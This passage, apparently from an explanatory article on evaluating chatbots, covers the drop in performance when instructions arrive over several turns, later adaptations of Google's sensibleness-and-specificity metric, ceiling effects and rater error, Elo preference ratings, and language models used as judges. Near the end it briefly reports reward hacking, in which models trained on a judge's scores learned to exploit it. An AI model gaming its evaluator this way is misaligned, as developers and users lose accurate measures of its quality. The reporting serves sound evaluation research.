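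One problem is to work out how long it will take a boy called Jay to make 60 snowballs. The simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. In later messages, the user says that Jay makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and finally that two melt every 15 minutes. The correct answer is five hours, because eight melt each hour and he gains only 12.

A chatbot that answers "three hours" before it knows about the melting has made a reasonable guess, but it goes wrong if it still relies on that guess after learning more. Laban and Hayashi found that models often attempted a full answer too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then built on their own mistakes. A rater judging each reply might accept the early guess and reject only the final answer. That label would be correct, but anyone using it to find the source of the problem would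 look at the wrong turn.

On average, models did 39% worse when the instructions arrived in pieces than in a single message. Splitting the instructions also changed their wording, so Laban and Hayashi tested a version that gave all the pieces together as a list. Performance stayed at about 95% of the original level, so the rewording explains little of the drop. In a smaller experiment with two models, spreading the instructions over just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

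The models also became much less predictable. Laban and Hayashi ran each task ten times and measured a model's aptitude by its 90th-percentile score, which shows how well it does when things go well. Unreliability was the gap between that score and the 10th percentile:

$$U = \text{percentile}_{90} - \text{percentile}_{10}$$

Moving from one message to several reduced aptitude by 16% on average, but more than doubled unreliability. Good and bad runs of the same task differed by about 50 points out of 100, so a rater who happened to see a good run would greatly overestimate the model.

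GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had some of the highest scores when they received complete instructions in a single message, but they lost about as large a share of their performance as much smaller models when the instructions were spread over several messages. Single-reply tests like Google's fixed openings can miss this loss. Laban and Hayashi also criticise newer tests that use longer conversations but treat each turn as a separate task. They argue that such tests overestimate how well models cope when users reveal what they want gradually.

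The results don't transfer directly to open-domain chat. The tasks had answers that a program could score, which small talk usually lacks. The users were simulated by a language model that revealed one fact at a time, and real users behave differently. Laban and Hayashi think real conversations would probably go worse, because their simulated users stayed on topic and always gave enough information in the end. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the drop may be different for newer ones.

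The cause is also in dispute. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models can solve these tasks but misunderstand users who explain what they want piece by piece. They report a method that substantially reduces the loss across several models. If they are right, an evaluator would need to know what the user meant as well as what the chatbot said, but an SSA rater reading a stranger's conversation can only guess what the user meant.

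## Who has used SSA since, and does it still separate good chatbots from better ones?

Since 2020, researchers have had raters use SSA's two questions to judge a Covid-19 helpline, a film chatbot small enough to run on a phone, a Korean chatbot that calls older people and a system that discusses Wikipedia articles. Each team changed the test in some way, so their scores aren't comparable. In some recent tests, raters judged nearly every reply both sensible and specific, which makes it hard to tell a good chatbot from a better one.

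### The same score with different rules

*A Multilingual African Embedding for FAQ Chatbots* (Ben Elhaj Mabrouk, Ben Haj Hmida and colleagues, 2021) describes a chatbot that answered questions about Covid-19 in seven languages and dialects, including Tunisian Arabic, Igbo, Yorùbá and Hausa. It matched each question to a stored answer, and 34,800 people used it between March and June 2020. Three judges labelled 100 conversations with 20 questions each. They found 68% of the replies sensible and 60% specific, for an SSA of 64%.

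The judges were to call a reply specific if it was close to the topic under discussion. That is easier to satisfy than Google's definition, because almost any stored answer about Covid-19 would qualify in a conversation about Covid-19. Of the sensible replies, 88% were also specific, compared with 77% of people's sensible replies in Google's study. But the researchers also give a stricter example, in which "Be safe" fails as an answer to someone who asks how to protect themselves, so it is unclear which standard the judges applied.

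Gerhard-Young and colleagues at Apple evidently counted some nonsensical replies as specific, which inflated their SSA scores. Raters found 80% of their larger chatbot's replies sensible and 92% specific, so between 72% and 80% must have been both. Google's rule counts only replies that are both as specific, which would lower the chatbot's SSA from the published 86% to between 76% and 80%.

The closest copy of Google's procedure comes from the Korean company NAVER. In *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models*, Bae, Kwak and colleagues (2022) built a chatbot to hold regular, friendly conversations with older people who live alone. They collected 100 conversations with it, and five independent crowdworkers voted on each reply. They thought Google's scores would be hard to compare with theirs because their chatbot had a fixed role and the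 questions were in Korean, so they measured a new human score from 100 transcribed phone calls in which workers played the chatbot's part. People scored 89% and the chatbot 86%.

Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, replaced the yes/no answers with five-point scales. Their systems had to reply using a given passage from Wikipedia, and three annotators rated each system's replies in 100 conversations. They also defined sensibleness mostly as being understandable, and told annotators to lower the specificity score of a clear reply that ignored the user's question. Under Google's definition, such a reply would probably fail on sensibleness because it is out of context.

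The rescaled ratings run from 0 to 1, as pass rates do, but they don't measure the share of replies that passed. If the lowest rating counts as 0 and the highest as 1, a score of 0.75 could mean that every reply was "mostly specific", or that three quarters got the highest rating and the rest got the lowest.

| Chatbot | Sensible | Specific | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 helpline | 68% | 60% | "Specific" meant close to the topic |
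| Apple's larger film chatbot | 80% | 92% | Nonsense could count as specific |
| NAVER's chatbot for older people | 94% | 78% | Korean, with a fixed role and a new human score |
| Chawla and colleagues' best system | 0.85 | 0.77 | Average on a five-point scale |

A ranking of these by specificity would not be credible. It would put Apple's chatbot, which is small enough to run on a phone, first and far ahead of the people in Google's study, who scored 75%.

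Even for a single chatbot, the result depends on who judges and how. Before the SSA test, Bae and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with NAVER's chatbot and press a button whenever a reply needed fixing. The workers rejected 1.9% of its replies for not making sense. When outside raters voted on replies from other conversations, they found that 6% did not make sense. People in a conversation may let small oddities pass, especially if rejecting a reply takes an extra step.

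Rater agreement figures can't be compared directly across papers either. *Multiturn dialogue generation by modeling sentence-level and discourse-level contexts* reports that at least three of four annotators gave the same label for sensibleness 83.5% of the time, and that all four did so 48% of the time. If the labels were yes/no, only about 71% of pairs of annotators agreed, so the 83.5% figure doesn't show better agreement than the 76% for Meena.

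Bae and colleagues report 66.5% agreement on specificity and an alpha of 0.45. If agreement means the share of pairs of labels that match, alpha for yes/no labels could be at most 0.33, so they must have calculated at least one of these figures differently.

### When nearly every reply passes

Nobody seems to have published an SSA score, under Google's rules, for any leading chatbot of 2025 or 2026. The closest recent results are for versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

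*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Multimodal Reward Decomposition* (2025) tests a way of training a chatbot when people have rated only whole conversations. A language model estimates how much each message contributed to the overall rating, using the transcript and signs such as the listener's smiles and tone of voice. The researchers used these estimates to tune Llama 2. They then showed crowdworkers replies from several systems and asked about nine qualities, including whether the workers would talk to the system again.

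| Conversations | Replies from | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Would talk again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video calls | People | 79% | 76% | 9% | 8% |
| Video calls | Llama 2 | 94% | 86% | 9% | 16% |
| Video calls | Llama 2, tuned | 95% | 90% | 22% | 21% |
| Synthetic social chats | GPT-3.5 | 97% | 97% | 3% | 3% |
| Synthetic social chats | Llama 2 | 99% | 98% | 4% | 5% |
| Synthetic social chats | Llama 2, tuned | 99% | 99% | 6% | 6% |
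| Emotional support | Llama 2 | 92% | 89% | 14% | 17% |
| Emotional support | Llama 2, tuned | 77% | 76% | 29% | 40% |

On the synthetic chats, which GPT-3.5 wrote, seven of the eight systems scored at least 97% on both sensibleness and specificity, so the scores can't usefully rank those seven. On the video calls, Llama 2 scored 15 points higher than people on sensibleness, probably because the transcripts contain fillers such as "Mhm", which are fine in a call but make poor written replies.

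The wording may also have raised the scores. The study follows earlier protocols, including the one in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation with Local Implicit Multimodal Feedback* (Lee and colleagues, 2024). In that paper's version, raters mark the replies that did not make sense and the result is then reversed, so a reply passes unless someone objects to it. LaMDA's raters had to reject a reply whenever they were in doubt.

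A high pass rate is a problem because the remaining differences are small. Suppose a developer halves the share of replies that fail, from $1-p_1$ to $1-p_2$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about this many replies from each version:

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

| Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Replies needed per version |
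|---|---|---|
| 70% | 85% | about 120 |
| 90% | 95% | about 430 |
| 98% | 99% | about 2,300 |
| 99% | 99.5% | about 4,700 |

Google's 1,477 fixed openings would easily detect the first two improvements but would often miss the others. In one real case, NAVER trained its chatbot further on corrected conversations, and the share of replies that workers rejected fell from 2.6% to 2.0%. With about 1,500 replies per version, that difference is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

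Mistakes by raters make matters worse. If raters wrongly reject a share $e$ of good replies and wrongly accept a share $f$ of bad ones, a chatbot with a true pass rate of $q$ will score

$$(1-e)\,q + f\,(1-q)$$

With $e$ at 2% and $f$ at 30%, a chatbot whose true pass rate is 99% scores 97.3%, and about three quarters of its recorded failures are good replies that raters misjudged. At a true pass rate of 70%, misjudged replies make up only 6% of recorded failures. A developer who reads through the failures of a very good chatbot may therefore find mostly rater errors.

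High pass rates also make agreement between raters look better than it is. NAVER's raters agreed on sensibleness 85% of the time and Meena's 76%, but the alphas were almost the same (0.41 and 0.42). In *Multi-Objective Aligned Small Language Model Framework for SUD Patient Dialogue Generation* (2026), five doctoral students checked 51 decisions by a language model, and the majority accepted 47 of them. The students agreed with the majority 90% of the time on average, but a rater who accepted every decision would have agreed with it 92% of the time.

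Finer scales let raters make smaller distinctions, but they don't guarantee that similar systems will get clearly different scores. Three of the systems that Chawla and colleagues tested scored between 0.842 and 0.853 for sensibleness, a difference smaller than the standard error of any one score. The systems' replies were short and often nearly the same, which may partly explain the close scores.

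A higher specificity score may no longer mean better conversation, either. SSA was meant to penalize vague replies, but in *More than Chit-Chat* (2024), a study of small talk for robots, language models had the opposite problem of being too specific. Their replies averaged 4.54 for specificity, compared with 1.66 for people. They were also much longer and scored far lower for keeping to the theme of the conversation (1.88 compared with 4.56).

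### Votes have no ceiling, and no floor

Developers now mostly compare chatbots through pairwise preference votes or have a language model judge them. Votes can still separate chatbots that score near the maximum on SSA, because one of two sensible, specific replies can be much better than the other.

Leaderboards often turn such votes into ratings. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the probability that chatbot A beats chatbot B depends only on the gap between their ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$:

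$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A chatbot rated 100 points higher than another should win 64% of the time. Adding 500 points to every rating wouldn't change the predictions, so the ratings show which chatbot people prefer but not whether any is good enough to use. If every chatbot became equally worse, the votes could stay the same.

Preferences can also hide a loss of quality. In the emotional-support conversations from *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Multimodal Reward Decomposition*, crowdworkers wanted to talk again to the tuned Llama 2 more than twice as often as to the original, but the share of replies that failed on sensibleness rose from 8% to 23%. The researchers count this result as a success, and people may reasonably put up with some odd replies from a chatbot that makes them feel better. The test used only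 100 samples, and the same trade-off did not appear in the video calls or synthetic chats.

Ratings can have the opposite weakness and hide differences that people notice. *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists in Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* asked clinicians to rate messages without telling them whether a person or a language model had written each one. Both kinds averaged about 4 out of 5, with no large differences on any quality. Yet the clinicians identified the source more often than chance, so the messages differed in ways that the ratings barely captured, though neither kind was necessarily better.

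### Language models as judges

A language model can rate thousands of replies in the time a crowdworker needs for a few, so a developer could in principle collect enough labels to distinguish a score of 99% from one of 99.5%. This works only if the model makes few rating errors, and language models have been weak at judging specificity. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models as Automatic Dialogue Evaluators* (2023) compared GPT-4's rankings of 32 language models with people's rankings, and found agreement above 0.85 for every quality except specificity.

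A simpler automatic measure of specificity did worse. Chawla and colleagues scored each reply by the probability DialoGPT gave it as the next message, so the measure favored short, bland replies. On a scale where DialoGPT's own replies scored 1, replies written by people scored 0.30. Changing a system's replies to raise its automatic scores rarely improved its human ratings.

Judges that look for faults tend to report too many. In *Soda-Eval* (2024), people checked 200 of GPT-4's judgments of dialogues. A majority accepted 33 of the 43 coherence faults it flagged, and 11 of the 18 repetition faults. In most of its errors, GPT-4 flagged a fault that the dialogue didn't have. With a very good chatbot, such false alarms could easily outnumber the real failures.

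More recent judges do better on some questions. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that help people write code, compared a model's ratings with human ratings of 360 conversations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.70 for how natural the conversation was and 0.51 for coherence. The model did better at ranking whole systems, putting them in the same order as people in 100% of pairs for naturalness and 84% for coherence. Averaging helps a model judge much as it helped Meena's raters. But these percentages cover only pairs whose human ratings differed significantly, so they exclude nearly equal chatbots, where developers most need help.

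*SimXAI* (2026), a paper on chatbots that explain the predictions of other AI systems, reports that a model judge agreed with people on coherence more than 80% of the time. They agreed on whether a question depended on earlier context about 90% of the time for one task and 77% for another. These percentages don't correct for chance agreement.

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) shows how weakly a judge's scores can match people's for a single message. The researchers compared several judges with human annotations of 50 samples of everyday conversation. Even after extensive work on its instructions, the best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, had a correlation with people of only 0.34 on intention and 0.35 on style. With so few samples, the true correlations could be from about 0.1 to 0.6. The paper also gives examples of reward hacking, in which models trained on a judge's scores learned to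 exploit the judge.

Model judges may also be more generous than people. In *LLM-as-a-judge for infection prevention and control and antimicrobial resistance impact*, human experts gave a median total score of 16, while Claude and Gemini gave 18 and ChatGPT gave 19. Generous judging moves scores closer to the maximum, and 95% from a model may not mean the same as 95% from people. A developer who replaces human raters with a model should therefore have both rate a sample of the same replies before comparing new scores with old ones.

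### What a ranking leaves out

A score for each reply is still useful when a developer needs to know whether a chatbot is good enough, as Bae and colleagues did before letting theirs talk to older people. They tested nine versions, and the share of replies that workers rejected ranged from 36% for the worst to 2% for the best. A ranking could have identified the best version, but not how often its replies were rejected. With that rate, a developer can decide whether the version is acceptable and check whether the next one stays below it.

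The labels also showed which replies had failed and why. A vote for one whole conversation over another would not have identified the failed replies. Nearly all of the best version's rejected replies failed to make sense, while a few broke a rule, such as the one against bringing up the current weather. The workers' corrections during testing gave the team 3,529 examples of replies to avoid, which they used to train the chatbot further.
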